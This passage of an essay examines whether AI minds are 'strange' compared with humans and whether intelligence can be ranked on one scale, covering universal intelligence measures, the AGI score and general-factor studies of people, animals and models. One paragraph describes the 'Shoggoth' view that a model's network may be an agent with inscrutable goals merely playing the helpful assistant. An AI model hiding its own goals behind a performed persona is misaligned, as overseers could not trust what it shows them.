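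Pierucci and colleagues are more interested in a fourth possibility, that a language model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these "xeno-representations". Researchers might find one inside a model, switch it on and off, and measure its effect on the model's behaviour without being able to say what it stands for. This would be a much deeper kind of strangeness than uneven test scores.

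Pierucci and colleagues base part of their case on mathematics. Finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, even if the list never ends. An idealised network with infinitely many internal states has too many possible properties for any such list, so most of them have no description. The mathematics is sound, but it applies equally to an idealised brain, so it can't show that AI is stranger to us than we are to one another. The researchers accept that experiments are needed to find out whether trained models use any indescribable distinctions.

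### The trouble with "savant"

Many people would call the weekday calculator in the table a savant, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel have reservations about Schneider's use of that word for machines. A person with "savant syndrome" has a cognitive or developmental disability and at least one extraordinary skill. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, is a famous example. The DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, doesn't recognise the syndrome. The term replaced "idiot savant", an insult that people have often applied to autistic people in general.

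There is some evidence that savant skills are more common among autistic people, but the stereotype of the autistic savant exaggerates the link. Many highly intelligent autistic people have no marked cognitive deficit and so aren't savants, and some savants aren't autistic. Joseph Straus, a scholar of music and disability, prefers to treat extraordinary skills as part of normal human variation rather than as something a person has despite a disability.

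Besides being impolite, calling a machine a savant treats the typical human as the healthy case and the machine as a damaged one with a gift. "Strange" isn't a compliment either, but it describes a difference between two minds without implying that one of them is defective. It also covers more cases. A superintelligence with no weaknesses relative to people wouldn't be a savant system, but it could still be very strange.

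### What would count against the thesis?

Any two minds are alike in some respects and different in others, so the claim that AI is strange risks being true whatever AI is like. Schwitzgebel concedes in a note to *AI and Consciousness* that similarity depends on which features you compare and how coarsely you compare them. At a coarse level even AlphaGo is familiar, since good human players also pick out a few promising moves and think ahead.

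The thesis can be tested once someone specifies the group of people, the tasks and how much difference counts as large. A sensible standard is how much people in that group differ from one another. If a machine differs from the typical member no more than other members do, it is familiar on those tasks.

*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes a way to measure strangeness with a single number. It treats minds as points in a space, where a point's distance from the origin gives the mind's overall competence, and the distance between a human point and an AI point gives the AI's "alienness". The proposal describes minds by constraints such as their senses, energy and memory, but the idea can easily be applied to abilities.

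The person in the earlier example scores 5 on both writing and interpreting pictures, and the machine scores 9 and 2. The machine is 4 points away on writing and 3 on pictures, so the distance between them is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A second machine that scores 9 on both is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 away. By this measure the second machine is more alien, even though its abilities are as evenly balanced as the person's and it is just better at both. The angle between the person's point and the machine's, measured from the origin, is about 32° for the uneven machine and zero for the balanced one. Distance therefore mixes up being better than us with being different from us, and something more like the angle is a better way to measure an uneven profile. Both measures still depend on the units chosen for each ability, which is part of the wider problem of putting intelligence on a single scale.

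The claim about profiles would be weakened if AI systems' strengths and weaknesses varied no more widely than a person's, so that a few test scores predicted the rest as well as they do for people. It would also be weakened if the surprising errors disappeared. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks. That prediction would be wrong if testers searched hard for such failures in future systems and found no more than they find in people.

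The pattern of errors matters as well as the number. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that the errors of humans and AI systems are correlated, provided that researchers find a good measure of difficulty. This counts against the extreme view that what is hard for a machine is unrelated to what is hard for us. But the condition weakens the evidence, because researchers who try enough measures of difficulty may find one that fits both groups. A correlation across thousands of questions is also compatible with a few errors that no person would make.

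The strongest evidence against the claim that AI mechanisms are strange would be a discovery that AI systems solve problems through the same intermediate steps as people and fall for the same illusions for the same reasons. The "persona selection model", which Pierucci and colleagues discuss, is a milder challenge. It holds that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. We could then understand the assistant's goals and habits in roughly the terms we use for people. The rival "Shoggoth" view is that the underlying network is itself an agent, possibly with inscrutable goals, and is only playing the assistant. A pleasant conversation fits both views equally well, so researchers would have to look inside the model or find situations in which it stops playing that role. Even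 if the persona selection model is right, a strange network could be producing the familiar character.

### Moral standing

People often treat intelligence as a sign of sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that the two may not go together in strange minds, so a machine could reason brilliantly and feel nothing. But if intelligence matters morally in its own right, a machine could deserve consideration without being at all humanlike. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, a later draft on "unhumanlike" AI, assumes that AI can be conscious and asks how we should treat AI persons who deserve full rights but live very differently from us. "Utility monsters" gain so much from harming others that a rule of maximising total happiness would favour them. "Fission-fusion monsters" divide and merge at will, which is a problem for theories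 of individual rights because they need countable individuals. In an excerpt, *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy AI that makes a million copies of itself just before an election's registration deadline. If the copies can vote, one rich individual can swamp the electorate, and if they can't, a million persons lack an equal right. A waiting period of several years would only postpone the problem. One possible solution is a "Policy of Humanlike Design", under which AI persons would reproduce about as slowly and expensively as we do and so fit into existing institutions. Without such a policy, Schwitzgebel suggests in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, we perhaps shouldn't expect AI persons to be humanlike at all.

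## Can general intelligence be measured on a single scale?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. No finite mind is fully general by this definition. People can't detect electric fields in water or hover while dodging a ball, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. A language model on a server in the desert with no power supply would fail too, but that would be a poor reason to call it unintelligent.

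Generality is a matter of degree along an enormous number of dimensions. To combine them into one number, somebody has to sort goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no uniquely correct way to do this. If one model puts a system's intelligence at 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. A more elaborate formula, such as one that penalizes incompetence at important tasks, doesn't help, because somebody has to choose it too.

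### Changing the weights

Suppose three AI systems take tests of maths, vision and planning, each marked out of 100:

| System | Maths | Vision | Planning | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 50 | 61.7 | 75 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 60 | 66.7 | 64 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 45 | 43.3 | 46 |

B scores higher than A if the three tests count equally, but lower if maths counts for 60%. If vision and planning share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when maths reaches about 42%.

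The difficulty of the tests also affects the ranking. Suppose the tester switches to a harder maths test, on which A scores 70 and B scores 15. With equal weights, A now leads by 53.3 to 51.7, although neither system has changed. Equal weights therefore don't give the tests equal influence, because a test that spreads the scores further apart has more effect on the comparison.

C does worse than A and B on every test, so it ranks below both under any positive weights. Making the tests harder or easier doesn't change this as long as each test still puts the systems in the same order. The result is a partial order, which places A and B above C but doesn't rank A against B. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument rules out a full ranking but not a partial one. They seem to accept such comparisons, since they agree that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

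People can also rank A against B without agreeing on exact weights. If everyone accepts that vision matters at least as much as maths, B ranks higher, because its 40-point lead on vision outweighs A's 35-point lead on maths, and it also leads on planning.

Leading AI models often outperform each other on different tests. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 came first on a ten-test index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), with 60 points to 57 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But Gemini beat it on three tests, so enough weight on those three would reverse the order. Similarly, on *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lead overall, but no model leads in every domain.

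### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a definition close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

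- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which a person, animal or machine chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game that pays out for a win is an example.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
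- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and keep to that limit on reward.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person gives 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that bets on simple explanations will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

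Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it does well only at chess, which the formula gives little weight because it is a fairly complex environment. A crude program that remembers which action brought the most reward after each observation would outscore it. The formula separates narrow from general intelligence without mentioning humans, which makes it the most serious attempt at the unbiased weighting that Chilson and Schwitzgebel think is hopeless.

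No program can compute K exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a usable test.

The preference for simplicity is also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler ones more weight. A hospital ward is a very complicated environment, so skill at running one would add almost nothing directly to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter could answer that an agent able to learn that job would also do well in many simpler environments. That may be true, but their formula doesn't guarantee that these abilities go together.

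### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore define K relative to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translator program, so changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. For this reason, they call K "nearly independent" of the machine.

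But K is an exponent in the formula, so a 20-bit change in K multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million. Suppose that on one machine, one environment has a 3-bit program and another has a 10-bit program. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second scores about 0.113 from the pair, and an agent with the opposite results scores about 0.013. On a machine where the program lengths are reversed, the two agents swap scores.

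How bad this can get was unclear until Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked it out. They use a version of the measure in which later rewards are discounted and scores lie between 0 and 1. Several of their results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when its own assumptions about environments match the weights in the measure. They proved the following:

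- For any AIXI, there are weights on which it scores as close to 0 as you like while the best possible score is as close to 1 as you like.
- For any fixed set of weights, there is an AIXI with different assumptions that scores as close as you like to the lowest possible score.
- For any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there are weights on which it scores as close as you like to the highest possible score.
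- If only a fixed number of steps count, there is a reference machine on which all agents get the same score.

In all of these results, every environment still has some positive weight, as Legg and Hutter intended. The main method is to pick a way of behaving and put most of the weight on an environment that works normally while the agent behaves that way, but never gives any reward again once the agent does something else. With weights chosen this way, even doing nothing can be a smart choice. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

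Their theorems show that bad weights exist, but not that all weights are equally reasonable. They call the machines in their main constructions unnatural, and a measure restricted to natural machines might give fairly stable rankings. But nobody has a good definition of "natural". One attempt searched for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translator to or from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

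A short translator isn't much of a safeguard anyway. One of the rigged machines needs only 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs, yet it makes AIXI stick to a given way of behaving unless AIXI expects that behavior to earn less than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere, which limits the partial order. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards one of them forever after that point and the other never. System C would beat system A in some game, perhaps one that rewards wrong answers. "Better at everything" therefore makes sense only for a limited list of tasks. This matters little in practice, because few people care about games that reward wrong answers, but the choice of tasks then depends on human interests again.

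### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet openly accepted a human standard in his 2019 paper on measuring intelligence. He objected to measuring skill alone because a developer can increase a system's skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. If one system masters a new game after 20 rounds and another reaches the same standard after 20 million, the first has learned far more efficiently, and Chollet counts that efficiency as intelligence. Roughly, his measure gives a system a higher score for a task the further it has to generalise, divides that score by the system's prior knowledge plus its experience, and averages the results over a chosen range of tasks.

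A fair comparison of intelligence requires the test-takers to start with similar knowledge. Nobody can remove the knowledge people are born with, so Chollet proposed tests that assume only what he took to be basic human knowledge. This includes counting, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that agents have goals. In his ARC puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

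Chollet's measure therefore can't rank all possible minds, and he didn't intend it to. An animal that finds its way by sonar might start with different knowledge and look slow on tasks designed around human knowledge. The tester also has to choose the range of tasks and how much each counts, so the weighting problem remains.

The full formula is hard to apply to current AI as well. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, in which players have to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments. That is impressive efficiency within the game, but the comparison leaves out the vast experience Astra gained in training, which Chollet's formula would count against it. Astra's score also depended on the setup, rising from 62.7% on the standard one to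 99.9% on one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

### Weights that suit a purpose

The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that weights aren't arbitrary when they are chosen for a purpose. An engineering firm that mostly needs calculations has a good reason to give maths 60% of the weight, and for that firm A is the better system. An economist could weight tasks by what employers pay for them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can agree, because they say generality is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. They object to a scale that ranks minds regardless of anyone's interests.

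An index can also be useful when its weights are partly set by convention. Almost no household buys goods in the exact proportions used in a consumer price index, yet the index is a good guide to whether prices are rising. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a capabilities index on which GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. A score of 150 means nothing by itself, but people can use the index to compare models that took different tests and to extrapolate the trend. They can't tell from the rise of about 12 points which abilities improved.

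Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that we stop talking about intelligence and instead measure a model's expected performance over a stated range of tasks. This makes the choice of tasks explicit, but the probabilities they assign to those tasks are still weights.

Dhar and colleagues also recognise that two models can have the same average when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore add a measure of "generality", which is high when a model succeeds within a narrow band of difficulty at the easy end and its success then drops sharply. Generality can't replace a measure of ability, however. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has only 0.11, even though it can do everything the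 first model can.

### A worked case: the AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent attempt to put AI on a single human scale. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. The paper scores AI systems in ten domains adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

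| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

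These totals no longer describe the best AI models. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, though several newer generations of models were out.

GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in each of the ten domains, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. People can accept this result without accepting the theory behind the domains as a final account of the mind.

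The totals are much less reliable, because they depend on how the domains are weighted. GPT-5 would score close to 100% if almost all the weight went to reading, writing and maths, and close to 0% if it went to long-term memory storage. Even "equal weights" depend on how you divide up the mind. Memory makes up three of the ten domains, so it gets 30% of the weight. Merging those three into one domain and weighting the resulting eight equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65%.

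Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible configurations. They say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and they recommend reporting a system's whole profile as well as its total score. They also decline to weight abilities by economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered treating AI as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also generate billions.

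In the score's favour, psychologists developed the theory of the ten domains before anyone argued about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a safeguard against choosing abilities to suit a particular system, but distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the later, discretionary decisions about how to adapt the tests for AI and weight the results.

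Adding up points also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system with 90% for speed and 0% for long-term memory storage can be generally intelligent, since its speed still earns it nine points. Hendrycks and colleagues share this worry, warning that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts. A sum is the wrong formula for such an engine, because the total can rise while the weakest parts stay the same.

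Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries stricter formulas on the same domain scores, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. The ordinary average adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them together and takes the tenth root, which penalises unevenness, and the harmonic mean penalises it still more. Fourati's own index averages the results across a whole range of such formulas:

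| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's index | 7% | 24% |

A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one part in a million. GPT-5's 16% depends heavily on that choice, and would be about 31% with one part in a thousand. If GPT-5's long-term memory storage score improved from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

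Fourati's case for strictness is reasonable, because many tasks need several abilities at once and a system that can't remember yesterday will fail at a lot of them. He also points out that GPT-5's strict score of 24% is closer than its ordinary average of 58% to its results on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and easier puzzles would have favoured the ordinary average.

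Even so, GPT-4 never scores higher than GPT-5 in these calculations. Improving one ability never lowers a system's total under any of the formulas, so a system that is at least as good in every domain can't score lower. But the size of the gap depends on the formula. GPT-5's score is about twice GPT-4's on the ordinary average and more than three times GPT-4's on Fourati's index. This difference matters for arguments about an intelligence explosion, which rely on such gaps.

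### The version that survives

The linear model can serve as a partial ranking over a stated list of tasks. On such a list, AI clearly progresses when each new system equals or beats the last at everything, as GPT-5 did with GPT-4. Superintelligence still makes sense as an endpoint if "virtually all domains" in its definition means domains people care about, rather than every conceivable environment. A full ranking is also possible given a purpose or an agreed set of weights for the tasks. How much information is lost in a single score depends on how strongly different abilities correlate.

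Not every pair of minds can be ranked by intelligence independently of what people want from them. This causes the most trouble for the term "human-level". GPT-5 wrote and calculated far faster than a person but stored no lasting memories of its conversations, so neither GPT-5 nor a person was ahead on every task. Even on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100% requires mastering all ten domains, which is more than many well-educated adults could manage.

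People who announce that AI has reached human level rarely say which scale they mean. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". The AGI Society pointed out that neither had specified a definition, test or threshold.

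## Do the abilities of AI systems rise and fall together?

One number can summarise abilities fairly well if those who are good at one task are usually good at the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the links between abilities are weak, citing "poor correlations" among intellectual skills between species and, to some extent, within them.

People's abilities tend to rise and fall together, and the correlations among AI models look even stronger. But even if abilities are correlated across a group of models, those models can still have a mix of abilities that no person has.

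### The general factor in people

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 if scores on two tests rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if there is no such trend, and negative if high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and researchers have found the same many times since. People with better verbal skills, for example, tend to have better spatial skills and memories. Ilić and Gignac report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) that the average correlation across a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

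Spearman explained this with a single variable, general intelligence or *g*. Researchers estimate a general factor like *g* by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. If ten tests all correlated with one another at 0.5, this sum would account for 55% of the variation. If they didn't correlate at all, it would still account for 10%, because any one of the ten tests accounts for that much by itself. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) says the figure is typically 40–60% in real sets of tests, while *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) puts it at around 40%.

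Suppose a general factor accounts for half the variation in scores on a test. If you guess someone's score from where they stand on that factor, your typical error will be about 30% smaller than if you guess the average for everyone. The rest of the variation comes from narrower groups of abilities and from skills specific to the test, so plenty of people can still be good with words and bad with numbers.

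Among people, *g* is less arbitrary than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about weights suggests. Krakauer cites research on several sets of tests that psychologists had built independently to measure seemingly different abilities. The general factors from these sets correlated at more than 0.95, so someone who ranks high on one will almost certainly rank high on the others. Burkart and colleagues add that *g* predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than specific abilities do on their own.

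### A summary or a cause?

Krakauer distinguishes the statistical finding from the idea, easily confused with it, that people have different amounts of one thing called intelligence. "Psychometric *g*" is the pattern in the scores, which hardly anyone disputes. "Psychological *g*" would be a single capacity that causes the pattern, and researchers have disagreed about it for over a century.

Spearman thought the cause might be a kind of mental energy. The psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested mental speed, and eventually the frequency of brainwaves. *g as bridge model* (Curry, 2021) reports that brain scans haven't supported this. A better candidate is working memory, which holds and manipulates information for short periods. Its capacity correlates at 0.6 to 0.8 with performance on tests of pure reasoning, but only at 0.3 to 0.6 with *g* as a whole.

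Two other theories explain the correlations between tests without a single cause. One, which goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, is that different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. If a mind has ten unrelated processes and each test uses five of them, chosen at random, any two tests will share two or three on average, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A mind with no general ability could therefore produce roughly the correlation found between real tests.

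The other theory, mutualism, is that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as a child develops. A better short-term memory helps a child to learn problem-solving strategies, and those strategies then make the memory more efficient. Curry compares this to the numbers of foxes and rabbits in a wood, which are closely linked because each species affects the other, so no third factor is needed to explain the link.

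All of these theories predict positive correlations, so the correlations alone can't show which is right. Curry also points out that *g* describes how someone compares with the average test-taker, not an amount of anything in their head. A person alone on an island would still have a working memory of a certain size, but would have no *g* score without other people to compare them with.

### Does Gardner's work help the case against a single scale?

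Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely for their claim about people on the psychologist Howard Gardner, whose book *Frames of Mind* (1983) argued that we have several distinct intelligences. They say Gardner holds that people are predisposed to particular intellectual operations and lack flexible, all-purpose mechanisms for handling information.

This is weak evidence of poor correlations. John Carroll's 1993 survey reanalysed more than 460 sets of data on human abilities, and Burkart and colleagues say it is why researchers now widely accept that *g* exists. Carroll's results do allow for distinct abilities. He arranged them in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. But the broad abilities are correlated, and a theory of separate intelligences requires them to be roughly independent.

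Gardner's defenders can fairly object that standard tests leave out much of what he had in mind, such as musical and bodily skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise mention grasping objects, understanding speech and responding to emotional cues. But this objection doesn't show that the missing abilities correlate poorly with the rest.

Their example of human vision is a better argument. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to make computers do it. Yet nearly every sighted adult does it well, so a test of it would barely distinguish one person from another. It would have almost no influence on *g*, because a general factor reflects only the abilities that differ between the people tested. The psychometric evidence would look much the same even if vision and verbal puzzles depended on entirely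 separate machinery.

### Animals

Researchers look for a general factor in animals by giving the same individuals several different tasks. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, experiments that gave mice five learning tasks found a first factor that accounts for 38–43% of the variation, much as in people. Most bird species have given similar results, except song sparrows, whose scores took two factors to explain.

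These results depend a lot on the tasks. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, gives a range of 30–60% for animals and notes that a different combination of tasks can change the estimate. If every task actually tests learning by association, a "general" factor will appear even though it is quite narrow. Burkart and colleagues think the findings in rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but they want further tests, especially in primates, before anyone equates the two.

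*A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a paper on pheasants, brings together the studies that give the best evidence for weak correlations within a species. In three of them, 8, 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations between tasks were below 0.25. But such studies typically have fewer than 20 animals. With 20 animals, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the correlations could easily be as strong as they are in people.

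A strong general factor within each species wouldn't show that abilities rise and fall together across species. Burkart and colleagues describe how natural selection could give a food-storing animal an excellent memory for places without making it better at other things. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, cites a meta-analysis that supports a common factor across several groups of primates, but adds that it is unclear whether shared mechanisms produce it. Primates are also close relatives with similar brains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim is much more plausible when dogs are compared with octopuses, which is closer to comparing people with AI.

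### The general factor in AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 3,862 language models from the website Hugging Face in March 2024, then removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose 12 tests, covering subjects such as school maths, law, medicine, history and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Both figures are well above those found in humans.

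Part of the difference comes from better measurement. People get tired and distracted, which adds noise to their scores and makes correlations look weaker than they are. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. If tests of people were as reliable as these benchmarks, the average human correlation would rise to roughly 0.6, which is still below 0.73.

The benchmarks were also more alike than the tests in a full human battery. None tested spatial ability, and nearly all favored models trained on a lot of text. Ilić and Gignac therefore compared them with the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, the best-known IQ tests. People's scores on those parts correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60, and the models' scores on the benchmarks correlated more strongly.

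More recently, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for even more of the variation, 75%. Knowing where a model stands on that factor halves your typical error in guessing one of its scores.

"General" means something different here than in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). A general factor is a pattern of correlations, and it can be just as strong among bad models as among good ones. Ilić and Gignac therefore avoid the term AGI and call their factor "artificial general ability". They leave open whether it reflects intelligence (the ability to solve new problems) or achievement (knowledge and skills from training).

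### Are newer models less alike?

Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models released in late 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so most of his analysis uses a few benchmarks for which many models had scores. Five of these cover general knowledge, two levels of maths, coding and advanced science, and 19 models had scores on all five. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores.

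This figure is partly an effect of progress. Later models are better than early ones at everything, which would produce strong correlations between abilities even if those abilities were only weakly related among models released at the same time. Krakauer therefore worked out how far each model was above or below the score expected for its release date. When he repeated the analysis on these differences, the main factor accounted for 77%, so release date explains only some of the general factor.

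He also analysed each generation of models separately, using four of the tests:

| Models released | Number of models | Variation due to the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer describes the rise and fall of the general factor. In his account, the AI companies at first all followed the same recipe of larger networks and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Then the companies began to specialise, and from September 2024 some released models that work through a problem at length before answering. These models did especially well at hard maths and science.

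The fall from 92% to 64% is large but uncertain, because the 64% figure comes from only four models. To estimate how large the main factor can get by chance, Krakauer shuffled each test's scores among the models, which removes any real correlation. With seven models and four tests, the main factor still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With four models, chance produces high figures even more often. A result of 64% is therefore compatible with a strong general factor or with none, and Krakauer presents it as a description that needs more data.

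In a firmer comparison, using five tests and seven models from each of the two middle generations, the main factor's share of the variation fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this to real differences in how companies built their models. The share could also have fallen because the later models were closer together in overall ability. If the spread in overall ability halved and nothing else changed, the share would drop from 92% to about 75%. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between these generations, so some tests had less room to separate the best models from the rest.

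When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and kept all the earlier ones, the main factor on the four tests never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. This method hides recent changes, because the older models stay in the sample. But one number still summarised the whole range of models on those tests very well. No group large enough to check showed statistically convincing evidence of a second factor.

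Krakauer also sees signs of trade-offs, where gaining one ability partly means losing some of another. After he removed the main factor, seven of the ten correlations among the five tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. But his method would produce about the same average without any trade-offs. Removing the factor is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average, so what remains for each model must add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on some tests therefore has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25.

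Models that did better on hard maths than their overall ability would suggest also tended to do so on advanced science. The same was true of simple arithmetic and coding. Models may therefore differ in their particular strengths as well as in overall ability, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Why do the models' scores correlate?

Model size may explain the general factor, since larger networks tend to do better at almost everything. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning questions. The average correlation between scores on different sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's size. Size therefore accounts for some of the general factor, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the one among people.

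Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes model size and rescales the scores, that factor split into two that accounted for 41% and 36%. But rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to have caused the split, so this result is poor evidence that the general factor was a stand-in for size.

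The effect of size is a problem only for some purposes. If adding more adjustable values to a network improves all its abilities at once, then those abilities do rise together, and size is one of the reasons. Whatever causes the correlation, researchers can use it to predict a model's scores, but it doesn't show that models have a single underlying capacity, because size might improve many separate skills in different ways.

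Shared training data raises the same difficulty. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers know the popular benchmarks and work to improve their scores on them. If every company adds more maths and code to its training data, maths and coding scores will rise together even if the two skills are unrelated inside the network. The correlation would then last only as long as companies kept making the same choices. Children at the same school also learn maths and history together, but they aren't designed to do well on particular tests, as language models can be.

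The choice of benchmarks may matter most. Most of the tests in these studies are written questions with definite answers, the kind of task language models do best. If every model scores zero for an ability, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did for long-term memory storage, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with other scores or contribute to the general factor.

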